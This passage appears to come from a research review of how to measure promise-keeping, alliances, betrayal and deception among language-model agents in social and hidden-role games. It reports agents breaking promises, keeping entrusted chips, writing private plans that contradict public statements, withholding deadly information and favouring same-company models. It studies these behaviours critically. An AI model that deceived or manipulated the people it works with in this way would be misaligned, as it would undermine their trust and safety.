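2. Match each promise to the speaker's next vote. The speaker keeps a declaration by voting for anyone except the ally, and keeps a vote call by voting for the target.
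3. Calculate the chance rate from the number of legal targets. With five players left, a random voter spares a given ally 75% of the time and hits a given target 25% of the time.
4. Correct for chance, using (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). Random voting scores 0 on average, and keeping every promise scores 100%.
5. Check a sample of speeches by hand, including some in which the labeller found no promise.

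In round 3 of the published Agent Island game, for example, the players mention four current no-vote pacts: XTFR with ZJLW, XTFR with PXBB, QSZX with FDDZ, and QSZX with PXBB. Each pact binds two players, which makes eight promises. The players kept seven, and PXBB broke the eighth by voting for QSZX. Correcting for the 75% chance rate lowers the score from 88% to 50%.

The score depends on how the researcher interprets the pacts. Including FDDZ's uncertain agreement with PXBB, which neither broke, would raise the corrected score to 60%. XTFR's pacts made exceptions for evasive or contradictory behaviour, and these exceptions could excuse almost any vote. Before scoring, researchers should therefore decide when a pact expires and which exceptions to accept.

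He and colleagues analysed 4,769 speeches from their games of Survivor and Dead Last in this way. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled the declarations and vote calls. It was given the rules, the phase of the game and the list of players but not the full conversation, so it may have missed replies such as "agreed" that make sense only in context.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and a simple program that looks for fixed sentence patterns repeated the labelling. Their promise-keeping rates and the original labeller's were all within 2 percentage points of one another, and all three ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.88). The program is an especially useful check because it doesn't interpret text the way a language model does.

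He and colleagues also read 40 labels that Qwen3.8-27B had found and the program had missed, and confirmed 34, an error rate of 15%. These cases were probably harder than average, so the overall error rate is likely to be lower. The check doesn't show how many promises all three labellers missed.

False labels tend to make agents look less reliable than they are. If 15% of the labelled vote calls were not calls, and the speakers in those cases voted at random, a measured follow-through rate of 83% would correspond to a true rate of 93%.

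### Kept promises after correcting for chance

In Survivor and Dead Last, agents vote when six, five or four players are left, so a random voter spares a given ally 80%, 75% or 67% of the time, respectively. On average in the study, a random voter would spare an ally 73% of the time and follow a vote call 25% of the time. The "corrected" columns below apply the formula from step 4.

| Model | Declarations checked | Ally spared | Corrected | Calls checked | Call followed | Corrected |
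|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 322 | 98% | 93% | 319 | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 83% | 37% | 93 | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 90% | 63% | 170 | 81% | 75% |
| Gemma3-27B | 75 | 92% | 70% | 257 | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 91% | 67% | 106 | 88% | 84% |
| Gemma3-12B | 74 | 91% | 67% | 170 | 88% | 84% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 79% | 22% | 137 | 59% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 85% | 44% | 289 | 87% | 83% |
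| Qwen2.5-3B | 46 | 83% | 37% | 175 | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 83% | 37% | 182 | 82% | 76% |

GPT-5-mini spared its declared allies 98% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. The gap is wider after correcting for chance. GPT-5-mini achieved about 93% of the possible improvement over chance, compared with about 37% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's figure comes from only 23 checks, which works out to 19 promises kept and 4 broken. A random voter would do at least this well about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o is loyal at all. But GPT-4o is probably less loyal than GPT-5-mini, because a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the checks were independent and the two models were equally loyal.

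Using one average chance rate for every promise can also distort the comparison. If GPT-4o declared all its alliances with six players left, the chance rate would be 80% and its corrected score 15%. If it declared them all with four left, the chance rate would be 67% and the corrected score 49%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate rate for each promise.

The kept rate doesn't measure how willing a model is to make promises. An agent that declares an alliance only when it has no reason to break it will have a high kept rate. GPT-5-mini gave 527 speeches and GPT-4o gave 474, but GPT-5-mini's speeches contained 14 times as many checkable declarations.

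An agent may also spare an ally simply because it has already picked another target. GPT-5-mini voted for the target it had named 92% of the time. If it named an ally and a target in the same speech, and voted at random the other 8% of the time, it would spare the ally about 97% of the time even if the alliance had no effect on its vote. To isolate the effect of the alliance, researchers could compare how often an agent votes for its declared allies with how often it votes for other players it hasn't called a target.

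Keeping a promise for one vote is also much easier than staying loyal over many. An agent with a 98% chance of sparing its ally in each vote would have a 94% chance of sparing it in three votes. At 83% per vote, this falls to 57%. The risk of betrayal probably rises as the prize gets closer. Researchers could follow each alliance until one ally votes against the other and report how many alliances survive each round. Even then, Survivor and Dead Last would be fairly easy tests of loyalty, because three allies can reach the end together.

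Agents can also keep promises to prepare for a betrayal. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes agents that played Avalon repeatedly and remembered earlier games. Traitors let early missions succeed to gain trust before sabotaging later ones, and did so more often at medium or high reasoning settings (75%) than at low ones (36%). The study also measures longer-term alliances by how often players choose one another for missions. Players with good reputations joined 45.6% more teams.

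### Whose calls the others follow

Across the ten models, agents followed their own vote calls 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Strong models tended to switch to another player's target when their own call lost support, while weak models voted for players nobody had named. Switching can be good coordination, but the 83% figure counts it as a failure. Recording whether each agent followed its own call, someone else's or nobody's would be more informative.

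Other players often followed the calls too, giving 65% of their votes to the named target, compared with 24% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive model. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with persuasion. If three players have already attacked someone, a fourth who calls for that person's elimination will appear very influential. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a tool that could help separate persuasion from good timing. After each public statement in a game of Mafia, the tool copies each surviving agent's conversation and asks questions in the copy, so neither the questions nor the answers enter the real game. Just before and just after a player calls for an elimination, researchers could use the tool to ask each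 agent whom it would vote for. The change in the answers would be a better estimate of the caller's influence than the final vote count.

Mirakhor (2026) takes a similar approach in a benchmark built on *Among Us*, a hidden-role video game. The benchmark covers more than 8,700 games and 21 model families. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, and the benchmark uses those reports to measure influence, among other things.

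### Who votes with whom

Vote networks can reveal undeclared alliances. Each player is a point, and a line connects any two players who vote for the same target. The line gains weight each time they do so again. The simplest measure of a player's centrality, or position in the network, is the total weight of that player's lines.

In the first three rounds of the Agent Island game, XTFR voted twice each with PXBB and ZJLW, who voted together only once, so XTFR was the most central of the three. FDDZ had instead judged ZJLW to be the "connective tissue" of the group and voted against it for that reason.

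Two agents can keep a pact without voting for the same player. XTFR and ZJLW did so in round 2, because each had promised only not to vote for the other. QSZX and FDDZ also kept their pact in round 3, but they split their votes between XTFR and ZJLW, and QSZX was eliminated. Researchers who measured only declarations would count QSZX and FDDZ as successful allies, while those who measured shared votes would find no alliance between them in that round.

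With *n* players left, two voters choosing at random pick the same target with probability (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1)². They would match in both round 2 and round 3, as XTFR and PXBB did, 3% of the time. This figure isn't adjusted for how unpopular each target was.

To allow for this, researchers can shuffle which player cast which vote, keeping each round's totals fixed and letting nobody vote for itself. If the players' accounts of round 2 are right, XTFR and PXBB would match in both rounds in about one in six shuffles, so their similar votes look much less suspicious.

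Bloc stability is the share of pairs voting together in one round who do so again in the next. Four pairs who voted together in round 2 were still in the game in round 3. Only XTFR and PXBB voted together again, so stability was 25%, compared with 19% for random voters. The other three pairs came from QSZX, ZJLW and FDDZ, who all voted against HQKM in round 2 but against three different players in round 3.

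A single game is too small a sample to support conclusions about a model, but anyone could run the same calculations on the 999 published logs. Murphy leaves for future work the question of whether clusters of collaborating models emerge.

### Does a central position bring influence?

In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu uses vote networks on a much larger scale. The Impostor Game has no shared resource. Three of its four players receive the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Across 90,720 games with nine models and five modes of play, centrality had a correlation of about 0.87 with "coalition efficiency", a measure of influence.

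This correlation may be partly built into the measures. Suppose centrality counts how often other players vote for the same target as a given player, and coalition efficiency counts how often that player's target loses the vote. The two would then be correlated even if everyone voted at random. The table shows this for a four-player game in which the player with the most votes loses and a random draw settles ties.

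| Other players who voted for the same target | Chance that the target loses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 100% |

Fu may define the measures differently, but some overlap is likely whenever centrality comes from shared votes and influence from the results of those votes. An agent that predicts the majority's vote well could score highly on both without persuading anyone.

The number of games may also make the result look more certain than it is. If the correlation compares one average for each of the nine models, it has only nine data points, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.97.

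If researchers measured centrality in half of the games and influence in the other half, luck in any one vote couldn't affect both measures. The two measures would still overlap in what they capture, so researchers would need separate evidence of influence, such as changes in other players' private voting intentions.

Another of Fu's results doesn't have this problem. Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated less successfully than agents that didn't, so knowing who one's allies are is not enough to produce an effective bloc.

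### Jurors and finalists from the same company

Agents might also favour one another without making any agreement. Murphy tests for this in Agent Island's jury votes, using only games whose two finalists came from different companies. Murphy uses a regression to compare how often jurors support a finalist from their own company with how often other jurors support finalists from that company. The regression gives each company's finalists their own baseline popularity, so a company with strong models doesn't appear biased just because its finalists win many votes. The error estimates account for correlation between votes in the same game.

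Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), based on 3,601 observations. Murphy defines an observation as one juror paired with one finalist, so each vote should produce two observations and the total should be even. Because 3,601 is odd, it may instead count votes, which would mean about 720 games.

The estimates differ between companies. The intervals below are approximate and follow from the published p-values.

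| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own jurors | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | entirely above 6 |
| Google | 10.4 points | −3 to 24 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | −2 to 17 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | −2 to 9 |

Murphy concludes that the effect is concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, but only OpenAI's estimate is clearly above zero. The estimates for Google and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from Anthropic's. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is better supported (p below about 0.03, if the two estimates are independent).

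A juror that favours the finalist from its own company may be recognising the company's writing style. It may instead prefer that finalist's speech because it makes the kind of argument the juror would have made, since models from one company probably have similar training. To test whether style matters, researchers could have another model rewrite both final speeches in a neutral style before the jury reads them. They could separately ask jurors to guess which finalist came from their own company. If jurors guessed no better than chance but still favoured that finalist, recognition would be an unlikely explanation.

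Sounding alike can also hurt players. In lechmazur's logs, Claude 3.5 Haiku described two rivals' statements as "almost templated", and QSZX made a similar accusation in Agent Island. But both agents were comparing two other players, and they might be less suspicious of a player who sounded like them.

The preference could also come from alliances formed earlier in the game. If models from the same company cooperate more easily, a juror may simply be rewarding a former ally. Researchers could check this by adding variables to the regression for whether the juror and the finalist had a pact and whether the finalist voted to eliminate the juror.

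Differences between models from the same company may also explain part of the effect. OpenAI's models range from GPT-5.5 to o4-mini, which won none of its 30 games, but the regression gives them all the same baseline. A game with several OpenAI models is likely to have more OpenAI jurors, and an OpenAI model that reaches the final may be unusually strong because it outlasted the others. Every juror would then be more likely to support it, and the regression would count some of that support as company preference. A better test would compare jurors in the same game, who all chose between the same two finalists. The published logs already contain the data for this.

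These results cover only the final vote, so they don't show whether models from the same company form blocs earlier in the game. Applying the same method to elimination votes could test this.

### Betrayal the rules force and betrayal a player chooses

A betrayal is a vote against someone the voter has promised to protect. A researcher can tell whether the rules forced it by listing the legal targets to whom the voter had promised nothing. If there were none, the voter had to break a promise, but if there were any, it chose to break one.

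XTFR apparently had to break a pact in its final elimination vote, since it had pacts with both remaining opponents. It is less clear whether PXBB had to betray QSZX in round 3. PXBB had pacts with XTFR and QSZX, a possible pact with FDDZ, and no clear one with ZJLW. If ZJLW was available as a target, PXBB chose to betray QSZX. If PXBB had made promises to all four opponents, it had to break one, but only because it had promised too much. Researchers should count these cases separately, because an agent can keep making incompatible promises and claim each time that it had no alternative.

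In a game with a single winner, the timing of a betrayal is more informative than the fact that it happened. If five players remain and one member of a bloc of four votes against another, it has betrayed an ally when it could still have voted against the one outsider.

lechmazur publishes a "buddy betrayal" rate for each model in the Elimination Game, along with a rate for how often others betray it. Both use a very broad definition, under which a model betrays a "buddy" by turning on any private chat partner, even if they had promised each other nothing.

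The betrayal rate also depends on how long a player survives. In the first round, a player that has talked privately to one of its seven opponents has a 14% chance of voting against that partner if it votes at random. With three players left, a player that has talked to both opponents has to vote against one of them. Models that often reach the last rounds could therefore have high betrayal rates without being less loyal. It would be fairer to compare models round by round and count only votes in which the player could have chosen someone it hadn't talked to.

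In lechmazur's summaries, MiniMax-Text-01 and Llama 3.1 405B both say they betrayed a partner because of the partner's growing influence, strong alliances or unpredictability. Agents give almost the same reasons for eliminating players in the first round, so these explanations also show little about why they broke with a partner in particular.

Dramatic quotations are even weaker evidence. *A Game of Bots* has a language model pick the three scariest of 100 random messages. This method would produce alarming quotations from almost any large collection of messages about eliminating rivals, and it can't show how common alarming messages are or whether the agents acted on them.

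### The So Long Sucker experiment

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players negotiate while they capture and give away chips. They need allies to survive, but only one can win. The supply of chips is limited, and there is no vote to expel anyone. In January 2026, an independent developer published the post *So Long Sucker*, which describes an experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B that covered 162 games and 15,736 decisions.

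Gemini often offered to hold another player's chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them. It then announced that the bank had closed and kept the chips. This betrayal was a choice, because the rules require alliances to end but don't require anyone to promise to return chips.

The agents could also write private notes, which the developer compared with their public messages. The two contradicted each other in 107 cases. One agent wrote privately that it would ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but publicly proposed an alliance to Yellow. Notes like these can show whether an agent never meant to keep a promise or decided later to break it, which a record of moves or votes can't show.

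Writing notes was optional, however, and GPT-OSS wrote none in 146 games, so the method would find no contradictions however often the model lied. The absence of notes shows only that GPT-OSS didn't use the tool, although the developer takes it as a sign that the model produced plausible promises without keeping track of the truth.

The main claim about winning is that deception helps in longer games. In short games with three chips per player, GPT-OSS won 67% and Gemini 9%. With seven chips, the January post reports that Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. The project's later results page, *SLS-Bench v1*, gives 70% and 20%, from only ten games. Seven wins in ten is well above the 25% expected by chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The page labels the results "Exploratory", which seems right. The results don't show that deception caused the wins, since planning or accurate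 tracking of the chips may also help players win longer games.

The opponents may have been weak as well. A reader who played against the default models commented that Kimi kept confusing who held which chips and wrongly claimed that players had been eliminated when all were still in the game. An agent that loses track of the game may break a promise by accident or accept an offer that a more careful player would refuse.

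The developer also ran 16 games in which Gemini played against three copies of itself. The alliance bank never appeared, and the agents mentioned 377 times a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. Each of the four players won about 25% of the games. The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players.

The even win rates don't support this conclusion, because four copies of the same model must average 25% however badly they treat one another. The missing bank is more interesting, but copies of Gemini may have settled on turn-taking because they tend to make and accept similar proposals, without judging one another's strength. Each game still had one winner, so three copies lost despite the protocol.

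A better test would put two copies of Gemini in a game with two weaker models, hide all the names, and count how often each copy offers the bank to each of the other players. If Gemini can tell strong players from weak ones, it should make the offer mainly to the weaker models. If it offers the bank to the other copy just as often, the difference in the original experiment probably came from how the other players responded.

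## Measuring deception and its detection in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, the program assigns every player to a side before the first move, so researchers can score each vote and accusation without a model judge. A villager's vote is correct if it targets a werewolf and mistaken if it targets the seer, whatever reasons the villager gives. In Agent Island, by contrast, nobody could settle whether PXBB and XTFR were coordinating, as QSZX claimed, because players can reasonably disagree about when similar votes amount to an alliance.

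### One day in Werewolf

He and colleagues play Werewolf with two werewolves and four villagers. One villager is the seer and another is the witch, who has one potion to save the werewolves' victim and one to kill somebody.

If the witch saves the first victim, all six players are alive on the first day. A villager can vote for any of the other five, two of whom are werewolves, so a random vote is correct 40% of the time. If the village executes a werewolf and the other werewolf kills a villager that night, four players remain. Each villager then chooses among three others, one of whom is a werewolf, so the chance that a random vote is correct falls to 33%.

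A village can do much better than chance by believing its seer. If the seer inspects a random player on the first night, it finds a werewolf 40% of the time, and all four villagers can then vote for that werewolf. Otherwise, the seer clears a villager. The seer and the cleared player then each have four suspects, and the other two villagers each have three, so random votes among the suspects are correct 58% of the time on average. Across both cases, the village would cast 75% of its first-day votes for a werewolf, provided no werewolf also claimed to be the seer.

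The two best models in the tournament were right 73% and 72% of the time on the first day. Their villagers may be good at spotting lies, but they could also have reached this accuracy by sharing and trusting the seer's findings. When He and colleagues removed discussion, villagers' accuracy fell to about chance.

### How often villagers find a werewolf

| Model | Village votes for a werewolf | Chance | First day | Second day |
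|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 42% | 67% | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% | 41% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59% | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 43% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 43% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% |

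Qwen3-1.7B did far worse than chance, although He and colleagues describe the four smallest models, including this one, as not reliably better than chance. Its villagers cast about 20 of their 125 votes for a werewolf, when random voting would have given about 54. One possible reason is that a vote for a dead player counts as wrong, while the chance rate assumes that villagers vote only for living players. The werewolves may also have persuaded these villagers to vote for other villagers.

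The stronger models' improvement on the second day is hard to interpret. He and colleagues attribute it to the evidence accumulated from inspections and earlier votes. But a village that executes a villager on the first day usually loses that night, because another death leaves two werewolves against two villagers. The second-day votes therefore come mostly from games in which the village had already found a werewolf.

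High accuracy can even result from playing badly. In Insider, the group tries to guess a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one hidden player knows the word and tries to help without being noticed. If nobody finds the word, everyone loses. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the hidden player usually had to say the word, which revealed who they were. Qwen3-1.7B cast 75% of its votes for the hidden player, compared with 27% for GPT-5-mini, whose group found the word together and so had little evidence against anyone. Only GPT-4o was reliably better than chance in all six hidden-role games.

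### Why each side needs its own rating

A model may be good at finding hidden opponents but bad at playing as one, or the reverse. In Resistance, a game related to Avalon, leaders propose the mission teams, everyone votes on them, and the hidden traitors are called spies.

| Model | Rating on the Resistance side | Rating as a spy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 |

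GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-3B are nearly equal as spies, but GPT-5-mini is rated 693 Elo points higher on the Resistance side. As a Resistance leader, GPT-5-mini proposed a team containing a spy 43% of the time, compared with 78% for Qwen2.5-3B and 79% for random teams. When voting on other players' proposals, Qwen2.5-3B approved 22% of the teams with a spy and only 7% of those without one. A combined rating would show that GPT-5-mini is better at the game overall, but not that almost all of its advantage comes from finding spies.

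The rules may also favour one side. To correct for this, He and colleagues run games in which every player moves at random, measure the rating gap between the two sides, and subtract it from the gap between each model's own ratings on those sides. In Chameleon, where one player has to hide that it doesn't know a secret word, random play gives that player's side a 200-point advantage. In Werewolf, eight of the ten models rate higher as werewolves than as villagers, but after the correction the models are on average 23 points weaker as werewolves.

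The correction can't remove every imbalance, because random players don't use their powers sensibly. A seer barely helps a village that ignores its findings. Competent villagers can act on them, and the correction attributes the resulting advantage to the models' skill even though part of it comes from the rules.

A werewolf's success also depends on the villagers it faces. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models, but only 37% against villagers also played by GPT-5-mini.

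### Results for stronger models

The best model in the study by He and colleagues is fairly weak by current standards, but three public benchmarks cover stronger ones. In Foaster's Werewolf benchmark, each of seven models played ten matches against every other model, and the players elected a mayor who broke tied votes. In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a benchmarking platform it had launched with Kaggle. Kelly (2026) announced the first results in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

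In the most recent benchmark, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf (Patel 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*). Every player has a special role, and the good players' information can be false. The evil players know one another, and the good team wins by executing the evil team's leader, the Demon. One model plays the whole good team and another plays the whole evil team.

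| Benchmark | Games | Leading model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foaster | 210 | GPT-5 | rated 1508 as a werewolf; Kimi-K2 is next among the original seven, at 1168 |
| Kelly | not stated | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash is second |
| Patel | 386 | GPT-6 Astra | about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 |

A 430-point lead means Astra should win about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released seven months earlier. This is good evidence of rapid progress at the game as a whole, but it doesn't show whether Astra improved more at lying or at working out who is lying, because the comparison combines results from both teams.

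A separate leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, shows why that matters. It listed Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro only four points apart, but Kimi won 76% of its games on the good team and 74% on the evil team, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. These figures come from only 34 and 26 matches, so the difference between the two models may be luck, but similar ratings don't imply similar skills.

Foaster also reports how often each model's werewolves succeeded in manipulating the village. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 did so 93% of the time on both the first and the second day. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, and Kimi-K2 from 53% to 30%, which the researchers attribute to villagers having more information as the game goes on. Gemini still came second overall, winning 63.3% of its games, because it was a strong villager. Each model played only about 30 games as the werewolves,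 so differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance.

Foaster's descriptions of the models' personalities are less reliable. It uses exactly the same sentence to describe Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini, calling both "assertive and combative" enforcers. The rules also contain two different winning conditions for the werewolves, matching the villagers in number and outnumbering them. The second gives the village an extra chance to recover.

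Cost partly explains the small samples. Patel spent about $20,000, or around $52 per game, while He and colleagues' tournament cost about 4 cents per game in API fees. Researchers with budgets like Patel's would be sensible to test fewer models and play more games with each.

### What a win as a werewolf shows

Because the rules require some players to lie, frequent wins show at most that a model can maintain a false identity against particular opponents, not that it tends to lie. A win may not depend on a successful lie. Foaster describes werewolves played by a fast version of Grok 4 that said little, waited for the villagers to turn on one another, and then encouraged their mistakes.

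Losing as a werewolf isn't evidence of honesty. In one of Foaster's games, both werewolves were Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had attacked Diana, but the witch had saved her. One of the werewolves told the village that "we now know that was Diana", although an ordinary villager couldn't have known whom they had attacked. The GPT-5 villagers noticed and voted that werewolf out. The model was trying to deceive them but had lost track of what an innocent player would know.

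Researchers can learn more by measuring the effect of a specific deceptive act. In Undercover, a minority receives a slightly different secret word from everyone else, and nobody knows which side they are on. In one of He and colleagues' games, the majority had "telescope" and two GPT-5-mini players had "microscope". After a hint about an observatory, one of the two began describing a telescope, saying it would use its object to study the sky. GPT-5-mini was the only model to switch to the majority's word. Players who switched were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word.

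### Letting the model choose whether to deceive

In LieCraft, players choose before each mission whether to cooperate or defect, so the rules don't assign anyone a deceptive role. Five models play three missions per game, and the defectors learn everyone's role. The players add cards that help or harm the mission, discuss the results, and decide whether to continue. The cooperators can then accuse someone. Even five cooperators playing as well as possible would produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions because of bad draws, so a defector can plausibly blame luck.

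The table shows how often some of the models that Olson and colleagues tested chose to defect, overall and in three of the ten themes.

| Model | All ten themes | Fantasy quest | Financial crisis | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 10% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 61% | 3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
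| Average of all twelve models | 28% | 40% | 46% | 14% |

The models defected slightly more often in the financial crisis than in the fantasy quest, so an obviously game-like setting can't be the only thing that encourages them to defect. The insurance figures show that a workplace setting doesn't reliably encourage defection either.

Defecting isn't always unethical. In the criminal theme the moral roles are reversed, and defecting apparently means siding with undercover police instead of completing the job. Claude defected 26% of the time in this theme, and these defections were about half of its total. Including the theme in an average propensity to deceive makes Claude look slightly less ethical than it was.

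Claude, the most successful defector, won nearly half the time when it defected, compared with about 20% for the least successful models. Its result may be based on only about 45 missions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at identifying defectors in LieCraft. The detection score gives more points for a correct accusation when defectors are rarer. A correct accusation scores 4 if one of the other four players has defected and 2 if two have. With one defector, a false accusation loses 1.25, accusing nobody scores 0.5, and a random accusation would average 0.06. The models averaged between about 1.1 and 1.7, well above random guessing.

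Gemini's lead in detection is less certain than it appears. Only cooperators' accusations count, and Gemini cooperated in just a fifth of its missions. Gemini was also the most frequent defector, and it never played against another copy of itself. From the published rates, it should have faced about 0.9 defectors per mission and Claude about 1.2, so Gemini had more opportunities to earn the larger reward. Olson and colleagues conclude that models better at detecting deception also tend to be better at deceiving. Their top models fit this poorly, since Gemini was the best detector but deceived less effectively than Claude.

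The claim that all the models would "outright lie" also needs qualification. A GPT-4o judge sorted the models' successful deceptive speech into categories, and for ten of the twelve models it classed none of this speech as direct falsehood. Most of it steered the discussion or shifted blame.

### Deception without a deceptive role

LieCraft still offers players a role meant for deceiving others. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do without such a role. Four agents talk and then choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room. In a room with food, an agent alone scores 2 points, two agents score 1 each, and larger groups get nothing. Food is scarce, but the agents cannot vote to expel anyone.

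If the informed agent warns the others and they spread out well, the four agents score 6 points in total, or 1.5 each on average. If another agent takes the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and score 2, while the total falls to 5. By keeping the secret, the informed agent therefore gains about half a point, and the other three lose 1.5 points between them.

Casey and colleagues, who define deception broadly enough to include silence, found that the informed agent acted deceptively 73% of the time across 392 games with eight frontier models. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent, whereas Grok 4.6 mostly withheld what it knew. Only one game fell into the category for false statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge.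 When the researchers told all the agents that somebody was informed, overall deception dropped sharply in six of the eight models, but false statements became more common because the informed agent could now deny being that person.

This is better evidence about a model's propensity to deceive than a werewolf's lies, but it doesn't show how the models would behave outside a game. The prompt told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model could reasonably have taken this as a hint to keep quiet.

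Four Bridges also shows that distrust can be harmful. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for agents that didn't, though this is a correlation. Opus 5 questioned 84% of the honest warnings it received. A good test of detection should measure how often agents believe honest players as well as how often they catch liars, because a Werewolf village that suspects everyone may execute its own seer.

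### Partners who have to hide their alliance

Werewolves are allies from the start, but they can't protect each other openly. In one of Foaster's games, two werewolves played by Grok-4 both backed one of the two for mayor, and nobody else did. The villagers noticed this and eliminated both. GPT-5-mini's werewolves made a similar mistake when they accused the same villager in almost the same words.

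Shared wording can also make innocent players look like allies. Three villagers correctly accused a Gemini 2.5 Pro werewolf using the same argument, because they had all noticed the same mistake. The werewolf's partner pointed out the similarity and called them a "suspicious bloc". The village then executed one of the three, who was the seer.

Shared votes are somewhat better evidence. With six players alive, a villager with no other information should give each pair of other players a 10% chance of being the two werewolves. Two players voting at random choose the same target 16% of the time. If werewolves always voted together, seeing a pair do so would raise the villager's estimate from 10% to about 41%. If werewolves always split their votes, a shared target would show that the pair were not both werewolves. To avoid revealing themselves through their votes, werewolves have to vote together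 about as often as villagers do.

Sometimes an agent can best hide an alliance by voting against its partner. In another of Foaster's games, a Gemini 2.5 Flash werewolf reasoned privately that its partner was doomed and that its "single vote won't save him", so it voted with the majority to protect its own cover. Patel describes a more ambitious plan by GPT-6 Astra. The Demon was pretending to be an Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of its partners called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the partner and confirmed that it was evil, which made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team went on to win.

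The sacrifice weakens the werewolves less than it seems to, at least in six-player Werewolf. If the village executes one werewolf on the first day and the other kills a villager that night, the remaining werewolf faces three villagers. If the village then executes a villager the next day, the werewolf's next kill leaves one against one, and it wins. It therefore has to survive only one more vote, as long as the witch doesn't poison it.

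A vote against a partner may also be a mistake. In He and colleagues' games, GPT-5-mini's werewolves never voted against a living partner in 58 votes, while Qwen3-1.7B's did so 36% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random voting with six players alive. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, was probably confused about who its partner was, since it was among the weakest players overall. A model's private reasoning can help distinguish a sacrifice from a mistake, though the model may write it differently if it knows researchers will read it.

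Skilled secret partners could therefore be allies throughout the game without forming a visible bloc in a vote network. Because researchers know each player's role in Werewolf, they can check how often this happens. They could use a measure of shared votes to pick the most closely allied pair from the 15 possible pairs in each game log. Random guessing would find the werewolves 6.7% of the time. If the measure did little better when strong models were playing, it would probably also miss alliances that players in Agent Island were trying to hide.

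## Testing what causes the behaviour

Game logs show that agents vote in blocs, keep most of their promises and sometimes lie, but the logs rarely show why. The same behaviour could come from the discussion, the voting rule, the wording of the prompt or what the model learned about reality television in training. To separate these causes, researchers rerun the game with one feature changed.

### What a control run keeps fixed

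He and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by replaying four of their games without it. Each replay kept the same models in the same seats, with the same roles and starting deal, and left votes, mission results and winning conditions as they were. They also deleted the discussion phase from the rules so that agents didn't expect a chance to talk. They compared each deal with its replay, using 270 deals each of Werewolf and Resistance, 150 of Dead Last and 90 of Survivor. Their other group games with dialogue can't be played without talking, because talking is itself a move, such as giving a clue in Chameleon.

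A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers also need to know how much results vary between identical runs. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, replaying a day of Werewolf with the same text changed 14 to 16% of the votes. If a researcher rewrote one speech and 16% of the votes changed, the rewriting might have had no effect. The winner in Survivor varies so much between replays that He and colleagues compared ballots instead.

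Technical faults can also differ between two versions of a game. When a model's server is overloaded, a request may fail, and the program then plays a default move that looks like the model's choice. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) therefore treats games run under heavy server load as a separate condition, outside the main comparison.

### Four games without discussion

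| Game | Measure | With discussion | Without | Random voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | games won by the werewolves | 56% | 73% | not given |
| Werewolf | votes for a werewolf by villagers other than the seer | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| Resistance | games won by the spies | 59% | 70% | not given |
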